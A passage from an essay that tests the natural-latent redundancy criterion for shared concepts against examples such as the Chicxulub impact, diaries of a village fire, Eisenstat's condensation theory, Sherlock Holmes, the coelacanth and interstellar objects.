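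Some facts about the impact are probably lost. The light that showed the asteroid's shape and colour is now 66 million light years away, out of our reach. Geologists can date the impact only to within about 40,000 years, but they may be able to tell the season. *Seasonal calibration of the end-cretaceous Chicxulub impact event* (DePalma, Oleinik and colleagues, 2021) uses fossils from North Dakota to place it in the northern spring or summer, though other palaeontologists later questioned the data.

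| Fact about the impact | What one needs to recover it |
| --- | --- |
| An asteroid hit the Earth | one site with iridium and fractured quartz |
| The asteroid was carbonaceous | one site |
| Dust spread around the world | sites on several continents |
| The asteroid was about 10 km across | several sites, and even then the size is rough |
| It landed in Yucatán | sites at different distances, or the crater |
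| It landed in spring or summer | perhaps one exceptional site |
| The year, and the asteroid's shape | no known record |

"Any one site" means any site that still has the layer. Even in the deep sea, where sediment should build up without a break, the rocks often have a gap at the end of the Cretaceous. The impact is therefore strongly redundant over the places that kept a record, but only weakly redundant over the Earth's surface as a whole. The copies lay in the ground throughout human history, but nobody could have had a concept of this impact until instruments could measure a few parts per billion of iridium and someone thought to use them.

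### Are the sites independent?

Mediation requires the sites to be independent of one another given the latent, which here describes the impact. Knowing only that some asteroid hit the Earth does not make them independent, because the Italian clay still reveals the asteroid's class, which helps to predict what is in the Danish clay. The latent has to include at least the asteroid's size and class and the date and place of the impact.

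Even then, fallout at neighbouring sites is similar, because the winds and currents that carried dust to one Italian valley also carried it to the next. Water chemistry can also make nearby sites similar. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that the Danish clay is rich in certain metals because it settled in water with little oxygen. Other clay from the same stretch of sea would probably be rich in them too.

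As a toy case, suppose that two sites 30 km apart have iridium levels with a correlation of 0.5, even after allowing for everything about the impact. If the levels follow bell curves, then given the impact they share

$$-\tfrac12\log_2(1-0.5^2)\approx0.21\text{ bits}.$$

For sites as far apart as Italy and New Zealand, the remaining correlation might be only 0.05, in which case they would share about 0.002 bits. Adding the local winds and water chemistry to the latent would remove the dependence between neighbours, but the latent would no longer be strongly redundant, since a rock from New Zealand gives no information about how dust drifted over Italy. Whole continents work better as chunks, just as large groups of dogs work better than single dogs.

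Large chunks don't help with worldwide influences. The Indian eruptions may have changed the climate everywhere, in which case fossils on different continents share the effects of both the eruptions and the impact. According to *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event*, precise dating shows that the impact and the extinction happened at the same time, but scientists still fiercely dispute what triggered the extinction.

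How the impact caused the extinctions is uncertain too. Alvarez and colleagues proposed that dust blocked the sunlight for several years, so that plants stopped growing and most food chains collapsed. Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, argue that sulphur played a smaller part than earlier work suggested. Riddle (2026), in *Heat-trapping asteroid dust may have incinerated the dinosaurs within hours*, reports a proposal that fine dust trapped the heat from falling debris. People who disagree about these questions still mean the same impact, and they can recover most of the facts they agree on from many sites.

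### Cleland on scattered traces

Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, defended geology and palaeontology against the charge that they are inferior to experimental science because nobody can rerun the past in a laboratory. On Cleland's account, researchers in these fields find puzzling traces, propose rival explanations, and then look for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. Before 1980, the explanations for the extinction included disease, climate change, an exploding star, volcanoes and a meteorite. The iridium left only volcanoes and a meteorite in contention, and the quartz favoured the meteorite.

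Cleland thinks this method succeeds because most events leave far more traces than anyone needs. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, lava, rubble and a large crater, and any of an enormous number of small samples of this material is enough to show that there was an eruption. This comes very close to saying that the eruption is redundant across its traces. (Physics favours such an abundance of traces because waves spread outwards from their source and processes like eruptions don't run in reverse.)

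She also points out that any set of traces has many common causes, including the big bang, and that the most recent one is usually the most useful explanation. Mediation gives a reason for this preference. Someone who knows only that there was a big bang can still use the iridium in Italy to predict the iridium in Denmark, but the Italian clay adds very little to the prediction for someone who knows the details of the impact.

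The philosopher Derek Turner objected that nature destroys information about the past so often that the abundance of traces has no interesting consequences. His example was the colours of dinosaurs, which he said palaeontologists would never discover. Cleland replied that traces usually degrade rather than disappear, and that scientists keep getting better at reading them. Researchers had recently found grains of pigment in a Cretaceous feather fossil, and while her article was under review, two teams worked out the colour patterns of two small feathered dinosaurs.

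Her reply is a good reason not to declare any particular fact lost for ever. It doesn't show how many facts are recoverable, because discoveries get reported, while nobody can list the facts that left no trace. A fact can also be recoverable without being redundant. The evidence for the dinosaurs' colours came from a few exceptionally well-preserved fossils, and it might have been lost if those fossils had been destroyed.

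The redundancy criterion depends on Turner being partly right. If people could recover almost every past fact from almost any small set of traces, redundancy couldn't explain why they have concepts of some events and not others.

### Five witnesses and fifty manuscripts

Counting traces can be misleading, because some of them may be copies of others. Suppose that a battle is as likely as not to have happened, so the odds are 1 to 1. Five witnesses report it, and each is four times likelier to do so if it happened than if it didn't. If they are independent, each report multiplies the odds by four:

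$$1\times4^5=1{,}024.$$

The odds are now 1,024 to 1 that the battle took place. But if four of the witnesses are repeating what the fifth told them, the five reports count as one, and the odds are 4 to 1. If the reports go back to two independent witnesses, the odds are 16 to 1. As in mediation, "independent" means that someone who already knew whether the battle took place couldn't predict one witness's report any better by hearing another's.

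Now suppose one chronicler described the battle, monks made fifty copies of the chronicle, and the original is lost. If the monks copied carefully, any one manuscript is enough to recover the chronicle's text, so the text is strongly redundant across the manuscripts. It is also a natural latent, because once the text is known, the only thing left to learn about the manuscripts is their separate copying errors.

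If the chronicler was as reliable as each of the witnesses, the chronicle makes the battle 80 per cent likely, which reduces the uncertainty about it from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. Reading all fifty manuscripts doesn't reduce it further, because comparing them can correct the monks' mistakes but not the chronicler's, which are in every copy. The five independent witnesses would reduce it to about 0.01 bits.

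The iridium layer is a little like the fifty manuscripts. The dust at every site came from the same cloud, so the sites give redundant information about what was in the cloud, but adding more sites doesn't show how the iridium got there. If an eruption could have produced the same iridium-rich cloud, measurements at three hundred sites could no more rule out an eruption than measurements at three. The fractured quartz helped because it was a new fact about the cloud that eruptions didn't explain. The crater was better still in this respect because it isn't part of the fallout.

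Most people know about the impact from books, films and museums, which largely draw on the same body of research. These sources spread the concept, but textbooks that repeat the 1980 results add no evidence to them, however many there are. Rocks from another continent do add evidence, and so does work by a separate group, such as that of the Dutch palaeontologist Jan Smit, who independently proposed an impact at about the same time.

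### Where an event begins and ends

The impact began abruptly, but it is less clear when it ended. The collision took seconds, and the dust may have taken years to settle. Hot water circulated through the shattered rock for much longer. *A long-lived impact-generated hydrothermal system at the Chicxulub impact structure* reports dates for this activity spanning about 8 million years.

There may also have been more than one impact. *The Nadir Crater offshore West Africa* (Nicholson, Bray and colleagues, 2022) describes what seems to be another crater, at least 8.5 km wide, which formed at or near the end of the Cretaceous. An asteroid about 400 metres across could have made it. The two craters arguably belong to a single event if this asteroid was a fragment of the larger one, but not if it arrived thousands of years later. The iridium layer doesn't help us decide which happened. A 10 km asteroid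 has $(10{,}000/400)^3\approx15{,}600$ times the volume of a 400-metre one, so the smaller asteroid would have added less than 0.01 per cent to the iridium.

Better evidence can settle a question like this. Palaeontologists once thought the extinctions at the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, were one prolonged event. As Cleland recounts, more fossils and more accurate dating revealed two bursts of extinction roughly 10 million years apart.

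The French Revolution has much richer records than any of these, including newspapers, letters, court files and the diaries of people on opposing sides. Many independent sources confirm that a crowd took the Bastille on 14 July 1789 and that Louis XVI was guillotined on 21 January 1793. But historians disagree about when the Revolution started. Some begin with the Bastille, some with the meeting of the Estates-General two months earlier, and some with the crown's financial crisis before that. It may have ended with the fall of Robespierre in 1794, with Napoleon's coup in 1799 or with his coronation in 1804. François Furet wrote a history of it covering 1770 to 1880.

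People also disagree about whether the Revolution was a single event. Georges Lefebvre, another historian, saw four revolutions between 1787 and 1789 alone, made by the nobles, the middle class, the crowds in the towns and the peasants. The politician Georges Clemenceau insisted in 1891 that the Revolution was a bloc that people had to accept or reject as a whole.

Suppose the chunks are the archives of different French towns. A historian could learn about Robespierre's fall and Napoleon's coup from almost any of them, but none contains a further fact about which of the two ended the Revolution. Knowing only that there was a revolution also does little to make the archives independent. Explaining why young men left both Lyon and Bordeaux for the army in the autumn of 1793 requires knowing about the mass conscription that the government ordered that August. The natural latent over the archives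 is therefore a large collection of smaller facts like this one, and it doesn't specify which of them make up the Revolution.

This fits the way historians argue. Someone who ends the Revolution in 1794 can easily work out what a colleague means by a Revolution that ends in 1799, because both of them know what happened in between. Redundancy explains why they understand each other, but it doesn't make them agree on the end date. The Revolution that ends in 1799 is about twice as long as the one that ends in 1794, whereas the candidates for the cat with 1,001 hairs are so similar that nobody needs to choose between them.

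A defender of the criterion could borrow Wentworth's idea about the flower and look for boundaries across which relatively little information passes. Boundaries in time are dates when the situation before is an unusually poor guide to the situation after. The fall of Robespierre and Napoleon's coup both qualify, while an ordinary day in 1797 doesn't. This may explain why historians argue over a short list of dates instead of thousands, but the choice among those dates still depends on what the historian wants to explain. A history of the Paris crowds might reasonably stop in 1795, after the army put down their last great uprising, and a history of elected government in 1799.

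## Events with two witnesses, one or none

The asteroid left iridium around the world, but most events leave few records or none. Suppose only two people see a small fire in a village one night, and both write in their diaries whether the shed or the haystack burned. The village's other diaries contain nothing about the fire, and neither does a rock in New Zealand. So information about the fire can't be recovered from every chunk of the world, or even from most of them.

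### Four diaries

A small model shows how strong and weak redundancy apply to such an event. Edith and Oscar saw the fire, so their diaries, $X_1$ and $X_2$, both record $F$, which is either "shed" or "haystack". Grace was looking the other way and saw an animal cross the road. Her diary, $X_3$, records $A$, which is either "fox" or "badger". Hugh slept through everything, so his page, $X_4$, is blank. The diaries are accurate, $F$ and $A$ are independent, and the two values of each are equally likely, so each has 1 bit of entropy.

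Under strong redundancy, the latent must be readable from every diary. Hugh's page is blank, so the latent can only be a constant. This would be true even if Hugh had written something, because Edith's and Grace's diaries have nothing in common. The four diaries' separate entropies add up to 3 bits, but their joint entropy is only 2 bits, and conditioning on a constant leaves that 1 bit of dependence in place. A constant therefore fails mediation, so no natural latent exists under strong redundancy.

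The fire, $F$, qualifies under weak redundancy, because it can still be recovered from Edith's or Oscar's diary when any one diary is ignored. The diaries are independent given $F$, so mediation holds too. The animal, $A$, doesn't qualify, because it can't be recovered without Grace's diary. Adding irrelevant diaries changes neither result.

Two witnesses may not be enough if they make mistakes. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, weak redundancy means that leaving out any one chunk should lose little information about the latent. If Edith and Oscar are each right nine times in ten, their diaries together give 0.74 bits about the fire and either alone gives 0.53, so ignoring one loses 0.21 bits. With five such witnesses, ignoring one loses less than 0.04 bits.

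Weak redundancy also doesn't show who knows what. If Grace and Hugh had both seen a shooting star, the natural latent over the four diaries would combine the star and the fire into a single variable. Wentworth and Lorell's model of several rigid objects had the same flaw, since it lumped all the objects' shapes together.

### Labelling a latent by where one can find it

One solution is to label each latent with the sets of chunks that are enough to recover it. The label for $F$ is $\{\{1\},\{2\}\}$, because either Edith's diary or Oscar's is enough. The label for $A$ is $\{\{3\}\}$. Strong and weak redundancy correspond to two of the possible labels. The label for strong redundancy lists every chunk on its own, and the label for weak redundancy lists every set that leaves out one chunk.

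These labels form the redundancy lattice, which ranks them by how strict they are. For example, $\{\{1\},\{2\}\}$ is stricter than $\{\{1\}\}$, because anything that can be recovered from each diary alone can be recovered from Edith's. The lattice grows quickly, from 166 labels for four chunks to nearly 8 million for six.

The lattice comes from partial information decomposition, which Chan, Lang and Jenner describe in their survey of related work. This method tries to separate the information about a target that either of two sources supplies, that only one of them supplies, and that they supply only in combination. Researchers proved that no measure of redundancy can have all the properties they wanted, and have proposed many competing measures since. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he didn't find the method useful, because it deals with small systems and he doubted that a satisfactory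 measure existed for those. He wanted results about very large numbers of variables, which makes sense for a gas, but a fire with two witnesses is a small system.

The labels don't depend on any of the disputed measures, because they concern only whether recovery is possible. Their weakness is that they exclude nothing. Ignoring differences of wording, one can compute 15 different latents from the four diaries. One is a constant, one is $F$ and one is $A$. The other 12 all require Grace's diary together with Edith's or Oscar's. An example is the answer to "Did the shed burn on the night of a fox?" The lattice labels these 12 too, and gives no reason to think in terms of the fire and the animal instead.

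### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) does give a reason. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a fixed list, and a clerk looks up the answers in a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The only aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched.

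A notebook on differential equations, for example, could have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Copying the equations into a separate notebook for each subject would waste effort whenever a visitor asked about both, and so would adding them to a notebook on poetry whenever a visitor asked only about poetry.

In the version with probabilities, the questions become given variables $X_i$, such as the contents of the diaries, and the notebooks become latents. $Y_S$ is the latent that contributes to the given variables in the set $S$. Together, the latents that contribute to $X_i$ must be enough to reconstruct it exactly. The score for a set of questions $Q$ is

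$$\chi(Q)=\sum_{S\cap Q\neq\emptyset}H\big(Y_S\mid Y_T\text{ for all }T\supsetneq S\big).$$

The sum covers every latent that contributes to something in $Q$. Each latent counts only for the information it adds to those with wider tags, because the clerk always fetches those too. The score is at least $H(X_Q)$, the information in the answers. If it equals $H(X_Q)$ for every $Q$, the condensation is perfect.

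For the four diaries, one can compare three ways of organising the notebooks:

| Diaries asked about | Lowest possible score | One notebook for the fire, one for the animal | A notebook for each diary | One notebook for everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edith's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Edith's and Oscar's | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Grace's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hugh's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All four | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

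Only the arrangement that tags $F$ for Edith and Oscar and $A$ for Grace is perfect. The score also rules out the stranger latents that the lattice allows. Suppose Grace's notebook had "match" for a shed fire with a fox or a haystack fire with a badger, and "mismatch" otherwise. Nobody could then reconstruct her diary without also using the fire notebook, so recovering her single bit would take 2.

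The result depends on visitors asking several questions at once. If they only asked about one diary at a time, a notebook for each diary would be perfect too, and there would be no reason to have a notebook about the fire. Demski finds this assumption, and the rule about fetching every tagged notebook, hard to justify except by their results.

Demski also warns that some data has no perfect condensation, even approximately. Suppose Edith and Oscar each toss a coin and record the result, and Grace records only whether the coins match. No two of their diaries share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. But any two diaries determine the third, so fetching all three takes 3 bits when 2 would be enough.

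### When two condensations agree

Suppose two people organise the same given variables perfectly, one with latents $Y_S$ and the other with latents $Z_S$. Eisenstat proved that for every $S$, $Y_S$ and the latents with wider tags in the first set together hold the same information as $Z_S$ and the latents with wider tags in the second. In the diary example, both people must have a latent that is tagged with Edith and Oscar and equivalent to $F$. A more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, where some information may end up under neighbouring tags.

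In 2026, researchers worked out how condensation relates to natural latents. Given a good condensation and any group of observations, the latents that contribute to more than one observation in the group together form a natural latent over the group under weak redundancy. For the four diaries, this natural latent is $F$, as before. For Edith's and Oscar's diaries alone, it is again $F$, which also satisfies strong redundancy because there is no other information that only some of the group share.

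One can also go the other way. Start with a natural latent $\Lambda$ that satisfies strong redundancy, put it in a notebook with every tag, and give each observation a notebook of its own. The score is then

$$H(\Lambda)+\sum_{i\in Q}H(X_i\mid\Lambda)\le H(X_Q)+\varepsilon_{red}+\varepsilon_{med},$$

so a nearly natural latent gives a nearly perfect condensation. The theorem that two natural latents over the same chunks determine each other is then a special case of Eisenstat's. Condensation adds the ability to handle many latents at once, each with its own range. Part of the lumping problem remains, however, because the theory merges any latents that have exactly the same tags. If Edith and Oscar had both seen two separate fires, the fires would share a notebook.

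Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) looks for looser conditions under which people's latents would still roughly correspond. One of these, "almost perfect condensation", requires that a latent be nearly recoverable from any group of observations that includes more than a threshold number of the observations it contributes to. In Eisenstat's example, the latents are the biases of loaded dice, and each observation is the sum of two rolls. Each die contributes to many observations, so its bias can meet the condition. If the threshold is two or more, however, the condition never applies to a fire with two witnesses, so it guarantees very little about the fire.

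Eisenstat also considers a random walk, such as a gambler's winnings over a long series of coin tosses. Two people might summarise it by recording the winnings at different moments, first somewhere near the middle, then within each half, and so on. Their entries won't correspond one to one, but he expects that a few of one person's entries will usually nearly determine any given entry of the other's. Historians who divide the French Revolution at different dates are in a similar position.

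### What remains for a single witness

Condensation keeps Grace's animal, which weak redundancy discards, because the two theories have different aims. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Alice draws a picture in green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy of only the green ones, and Bob adds purple lines of his own. Someone who wants to predict Bob's picture from Alice's should remember her green lines, which are the natural latent, and forget her purple ones. In condensation, someone might ask about Alice's picture itself, so her purple lines need a notebook too.

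Writing private information in a notebook doesn't make it very objective, though. Suppose Grace's diary records whether she had toothache as well as what she recorded about the animal. Both facts have the same tag, so they form one latent. Eisenstat's theorem guarantees that everyone's version of this latent holds the same two bits, namely what is in her diary, but it doesn't separate the animal from the toothache.

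Agreement is even weaker when private information sits below something shared. Suppose Edith's diary records the fire and whether she had a headache. One person could put the headache in her private notebook. Another could record "match" if the shed burned and she had a headache, or if the haystack burned and she didn't, and "mismatch" otherwise. Anyone who fetches the private notebook also fetches the fire notebook, and can work out the headache from the two together. Both arrangements are perfect, but neither private latent on its own gives any information about the other.

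The model understates the redundancy in Grace's own evidence because it treats what she saw as a single bit. The animal's colour, tail and walk were each evidence that it was a fox, and she could still remember it the next morning. Information about the fox was therefore redundant across the parts of her experience and over time, much as information about a visitor's identity is redundant across face and voice. This explains why Grace has a concept of the fox, but not how anyone else could have one.

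If Grace tells ten neighbours about the fox she saw, there will be eleven memories of it, and weak redundancy will hold over the village. The neighbours' memories are copies of hers, so they don't make the story any more likely to be true. They are also a poor explanation of why the neighbours share the concept, because they exist only because Grace shared it. A defender of the redundancy criterion could appeal to such copies for any event that people talk about, so one should be wary of this reply. Before she spoke, the neighbours needed to be able to understand "a fox crossed the road last night", and they had learned what foxes and roads are from elsewhere.

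### A lost fire and the first person on Mars

*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes work on natural latents for relying on a small number of examples, such as gases, dogs, teacups and biased coins. Its own list adds monogamy and consciousness but leaves out mathematical concepts for now. It ends with further suggestions, including unicorns, magic and "the least non-interesting number". For many such concepts there is no record of the thing itself, because it has vanished, doesn't exist yet, never will, or isn't the kind of thing that leaves traces.

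Take the largest fire in Britain in 6000 BC. There was almost certainly a largest one, but suppose that no trace of it remains and that it was equally likely to have been in any of 1,000 districts. Its location $L$ has about 10 bits of uncertainty, and no set of present-day observations reduces this:

$$I(L;X_1,\dots,X_n)=0.$$

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that Alice can't rely on Bob having a latent that fixes $L$, since he can explain every observation without one. In condensation, including $L$ in a notebook would add 10 bits to every request that used the notebook, without helping to answer any of them.

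People still understand the description because they know about fires, Britain, sizes and dates, and there is plenty of redundant information about each. They can also safely infer from general knowledge of fires that this one was hot and produced smoke. They share a way of specifying the fire but have no information about which fire fits it. If nobody had ever thought of the fire, there would be no concept for the theory to explain.

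The first person to walk on Mars raises the same problem about the future. Space agencies' plans exist in many copies, but they contain very little information about who that person will be. Picking one person out of everybody alive takes about 33 bits. If the plans narrowed the field to 500 equally likely astronauts, identifying the right one would still take about 9 bits. The person may also not have been born yet.

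Today's engineers understand each other when they discuss the first person on Mars, and they would still have done so if nobody ever got there. What the phrase means now therefore can't depend on newspapers printed after a landing. A defender could still point out that the name would be a natural latent over those newspapers, since almost any of them would give it and the formulas don't require anyone to have seen the chunks already. People today would not know the latent's value, just as most people don't know the dog genome.

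The theory can explain the phrase more easily than "my grandmother", because the phrase doesn't yet depend on one particular person. It works like Ben's thought about the first ginger cat born in 2020.

### Sherlock Holmes

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing a computer-generated video of a "squirgle", a strange object that exists nowhere else. Viewers can still recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will stay where it is, and discover a scratch they had missed. The squirgle counts as a thing to the extent that treating the images as views of one object makes them easier to compress and predict. Harry Potter is likewise a thing to the extent that one can summarise many books and films as depictions of the same boy.

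Sherlock Holmes fits this account well. Arthur Conan Doyle wrote 60 stories about him, and a reader of any ten would expect the next to feature a brilliant detective with rooms in Baker Street. Readers who have read different stories can therefore talk about him without confusion. The account also works where the stories are inconsistent. Dr Watson has a war wound in his shoulder in one novel and in his leg in another. More records might settle the matter if he were a real man, but there is nothing to find beyond the texts, which give conflicting answers.

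In a comment on the article, one reader objected that Harry Potter's appearance in so many places makes no sense without an author. The Holmes stories also have a single author, and they share Conan Doyle's style and late Victorian London as well as Holmes, so a latent that satisfied mediation would have to include the style and setting too. Wentworth and Lorell had anticipated part of the objection. They count the pattern in an author's brain as another symbol, like the words on the page, and say that none of these symbols has a referent in the real world. So the redundancy is in the symbols, and it can explain why readers agree about Holmes even though he never existed.

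Compression does less to explain our concept of the giant rat of Sumatra. Sherlock Holmes mentions the rat in one sentence of one story, and says that the world is not yet ready to hear about it. Having a concept of the rat doesn't help a reader predict the other 59 stories. The sentence exists in millions of printed copies, but a reader could understand it even if only one copy survived, because they would already know what giants, rats and islands are.

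### The number seven

Because the number seven is constant, one can "recover" it from any chunk, even Hugh's blank page, but it explains no dependence between chunks. The same is true of 8,391,207, so the criterion in this form doesn't explain why people use one number more than the other.

Redundancy does appear when the number describes something uncertain. Photographs of a nest from several angles may all show seven eggs, so the count is redundant across them. People also see groups of seven in many places, which makes sevenness rather like a kind with many instances. This works for small numbers, but people can understand 8,391,207 without having seen a collection of that many things, because the rules for writing numerals are enough.

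Calculations can provide another form of redundancy. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of $\pi$ has about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, because it might be any of ten digits. Two programs that use different formulas will print the same digit, and either output is enough to learn it. Different proofs of a theorem agree in a similar way. This may be the best explanation of why mathematicians who work separately reach the same conclusions. Making this idea precise would require probabilities for a reasoner who doesn't yet know every mathematical truth, because ordinary probability theory gives the correct digit a probability of 1 from the start.

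Demski explains that condensation has an algorithmic version, which measures the length of particular strings of text instead of uncertainty about random variables. A fact that can't vary is background knowledge in the probabilistic version and needs no latent, but it takes up space in the algorithmic version, so mathematics that many subjects use is worth putting in a shared notebook. Differential equations would have a notebook for that reason, and small numbers presumably would too, since instructions for answering questions about weeks, dice and music might all use seven. Far fewer instructions would use 8,391,207. The redundancy would then lie in how often other knowledge uses the number, not in records of the number itself.

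### Building concepts out of other concepts

A defender of the criterion can reply that people build such concepts from others that do meet it. "Unicorn" combines a horse and a horn, and "the first person to walk on Mars" combines people, walking, Mars and being first. This explains how people understand the phrase without any evidence about who that person will be. It also predicts, plausibly, that someone who had never heard of Mars would have to learn about the planet before understanding the phrase.

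The reply weakens the theory, however. With 10,000 basic concepts there are 100 million ordered pairs, and people have words for very few of them. If every combination counts as natural, redundancy limits the stock of basic concepts but doesn't explain why "unicorn" caught on and "badger with wheels" didn't. Some combinations can't describe anything. People understand "the least non-interesting number" well enough to see the joke, but no number can fit the description, because fitting it would make the number interesting.

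The reply also needs words such as "first", "largest" and "not", which don't name objects or clusters of similar things. *A Test Suite for Concepts* leaves everything but nouns for later. One could argue that people learn "first" from many queues and races, and that any large sample of them would be enough. But nobody has worked through that example as Wentworth and Lorell have worked through gases and coins.

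A more serious difficulty is that many of the parts are themselves singular concepts. Suppose two foxes crossed the road that night and Grace saw only one of them. "The fox that crossed the road" fits both, so we need "the fox that Grace saw" to pick out one. But that relies on a concept of Grace, which brings back the problem of her perfect copy. In the same way, the concept of the lost fire relies on Britain, and the concept of the future astronaut relies on Mars. A distant duplicate of the solar system would have its own Mars, and the first person to walk there might be somebody else. The concepts of unicorns and the number seven don't have this problem, because they don't depend on any particular thing.

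## Kinds with one, two or three known members

A kind with one, two or three known members can't be split into large groups, as dogs are in the theory, but it still has the two latents of any cluster: whether a given thing belongs to it, and what its members are generally like. One specimen is often enough to determine the first, but the second usually takes many more.

### The coelacanth

In December 1938 Marjorie Courtenay-Latimer, a museum curator in East London, South Africa, found a strange blue fish about 1.5 metres long in a trawler's catch. She sent a sketch to J. L. B. Smith, an expert on fish, who recognised it as a coelacanth. Until then scientists knew coelacanths only as fossils and thought they had died out with the dinosaurs.

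One fish was enough because so many of its features pointed the same way, including its fleshy, limb-like fins, its three-lobed tail and its hard scales. As a toy case, suppose the odds that a strange fish is a living coelacanth start at one to a million. Suppose also that this fish has ten features, each ten times likelier in a coelacanth than in any other strange fish. If the features are independent given what the fish is, they multiply the odds by $10^{10}$, making them 10,000 to 1 in favour. Ignoring any one feature still leaves 1,000 to 1, so membership is weakly redundant across the features of one specimen. (The features were informative only because Smith knew the fossils, so he wasn't starting from nothing.)

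Nobody could tell from one fish whether 1.5 metres was large or small for its species, or how much its members varied. Smith circulated a leaflet with a photograph and a reward offer, and in 1952 a second specimen turned up in the Comoro Islands. It had no front dorsal fin, so Smith placed it in a new genus, *Malania*, but it was an ordinary coelacanth that had probably lost the fin through injury.

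So the two latents aren't fully separate. Smith could identify the first fish without knowing how living coelacanths vary, but he had to judge whether a missing fin mattered before he could classify the second.

Fishermen in the Comoros had caught coelacanths from time to time and had their own name for the fish, *gombessa*. This fits the redundancy criterion well, because in 1938 there were plenty of coelacanths in the sea, whether or not scientists had seen them. The fishermen and the scientists had seen different specimens but formed concepts that translated easily. This still leaves unexplained how Smith could form his concept from a single fish.

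### Three objects from other stars

As of 1 November 2026, astronomers knew of three objects that had come from other star systems. In *Objeto interestelar*, Villellas (2026) compares the three: 'Oumuamua (discovered in 2017) and the comets Borisov (2019) and 3I/ATLAS (2025). Their orbits show that they came from outside the solar system. Eccentricity measures how stretched an orbit is, and an object bound to the Sun has an eccentricity below 1. These three have eccentricities of 1.2, 3.36 and 6.12, so they will leave and never return.

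Membership is again easy to recover. With enough precise observations, astronomers can calculate the orbit from either half of an object's track, and both results show that it came from outside the solar system. But the three objects are otherwise quite different. The comets released gas and dust, while 'Oumuamua showed neither. Its brightness varied about tenfold as it turned, which suggests a very elongated shape, and it accelerated slightly for reasons that astronomers still dispute.

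Two of the three known objects are comets, which says little about the proportion of comets among interstellar objects in general. Suppose that every proportion $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and that the three objects are a random sample. After two comets and one other object, the probability density is

$$f(p)=12\,p^2(1-p).$$

This distribution has an average of 60 per cent, but its central 95 per cent runs from 19 to 93 per cent. If astronomers had found 200 comets among 300 objects, the range would be about 61 to 72 per cent. Even if all three known objects had been comets, there would be a 5 per cent chance that comets made up less than 47 per cent of the kind.

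The three objects together supply about 0.63 bits of information about the proportion, and any one alone supplies 0.28. Placing the proportion in the right tenth of the scale would take 3.3 bits. The objects therefore provide too little information for the proportion to meet the redundancy condition, just as three flips provide too little information about a coin's bias.

The sample isn't random either, because an object's size and activity and the sensitivity of surveys all affect which objects astronomers detect (Bolin, Cooke and colleagues 2026, *Comprehensive Visible and Near-infrared Keck and Gemini Monitoring and Characterization*). Comets are easier to see because their dust reflects sunlight. When astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, it was about 40 times brighter than a bare nucleus of the smallest plausible size would have been, based on figures in Albornoz-Montenegro and Fuentes (2026),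 *Constraining 1I/'Oumuamua-like objects's size distribution with older, current and future surveys*. Their model suggests that planetary systems eject more asteroid-like objects than comets, even though two of the three known interstellar objects are comets.

Nobody knows how common these objects are. Albornoz-Montenegro and Fuentes estimate that the telescope that found 'Oumuamua had searched about 9.2 cubic astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). One detection in that volume implies a density of about 0.1 per cubic unit. But a single detection is compatible with a true average of about 0.025 to 5.6 detections, so the density could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.6 per cubic unit.

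Extending the estimate to objects of other sizes adds uncertainty, because their size distribution is "entirely unconstrained", according to *The Distribution of Earth-Impacting Interstellar Objects* (2025). For objects the size of 3I/ATLAS, *Nucleus and Postperihelion Activity of Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2026) gives a number density more than 20 times an earlier estimate, which had treated some of the comet's dust as part of its nucleus.

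Astronomers should find more interstellar objects soon. The Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year sky survey in mid-2026 (Lapointe 2026, *Rubin Observatory Spots Possible Dwarf Planet Beyond Pluto*). Albornoz-Montenegro and Fuentes expect the survey to find anywhere from one interstellar object every five years to 100 a year, depending on how the objects' sizes are distributed.

Even three members can show that a kind varies. A single exception disproves the claim that every interstellar object is a comet, though a few matching objects could not prove it. After the first two interstellar objects, astronomers had good reason to prepare for both active and inactive ones, according to *JWST/MIRI Observations of Amorphous Silicates in Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS* (2026). 3I/ATLAS widened the range again, because its mixture of gases is unlike any seen in Solar System comets, according to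 *High-resolution optical spectroscopy reveals the distinctive volatile composition of the interstellar comet* (2026).

### The only known moon

Until 1610 people knew of only one moon, and it wasn't obvious that "moon" was a kind. Ancient and medieval astronomers classed the Moon as a planet, along with the Sun, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus had the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, which left the Moon as the only one of the seven that still circled the Earth. In January 1610 Galileo saw four points of light near Jupiter, and within a few nights he worked out that they were circling it.

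When a kind has only one known member, it is unclear which of that member's features define the kind. If the Moon has 20 features that another object might or might not share, each subset of them defines a kind that includes the Moon, giving $2^{20}$, or about a million, kinds. If Jupiter's moons share only 12 of those features, they belong to $2^{12}$, or about 4,000, of these kinds. The shared features include circling a planet but not shining brightly enough to cast shadows on the Earth.

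Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* treats every object as a point in a space with a dimension for each property, so that robins form a tight cluster inside the larger cluster of birds. A kind with one known member supplies only a single point, which has a position but no spread. One can draw a cluster of any shape around it, with no basis for preferring one shape over another.

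The first moons discovered after our own did little to clarify what moons are like. Jupiter's four largest moons and Saturn's largest, which Christiaan Huygens found in 1655, are all more than 3,000 km across, as the Moon is. An astronomer with these six examples might well have concluded that moons are large and round. Astronomers now know of more than 400 moons in the Solar System. None of the others is that large, and most are irregular lumps a few kilometres wide. Early telescopes could find only the biggest and brightest moons, so the first six known were unrepresentative in size and shape.

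### What theory supplies

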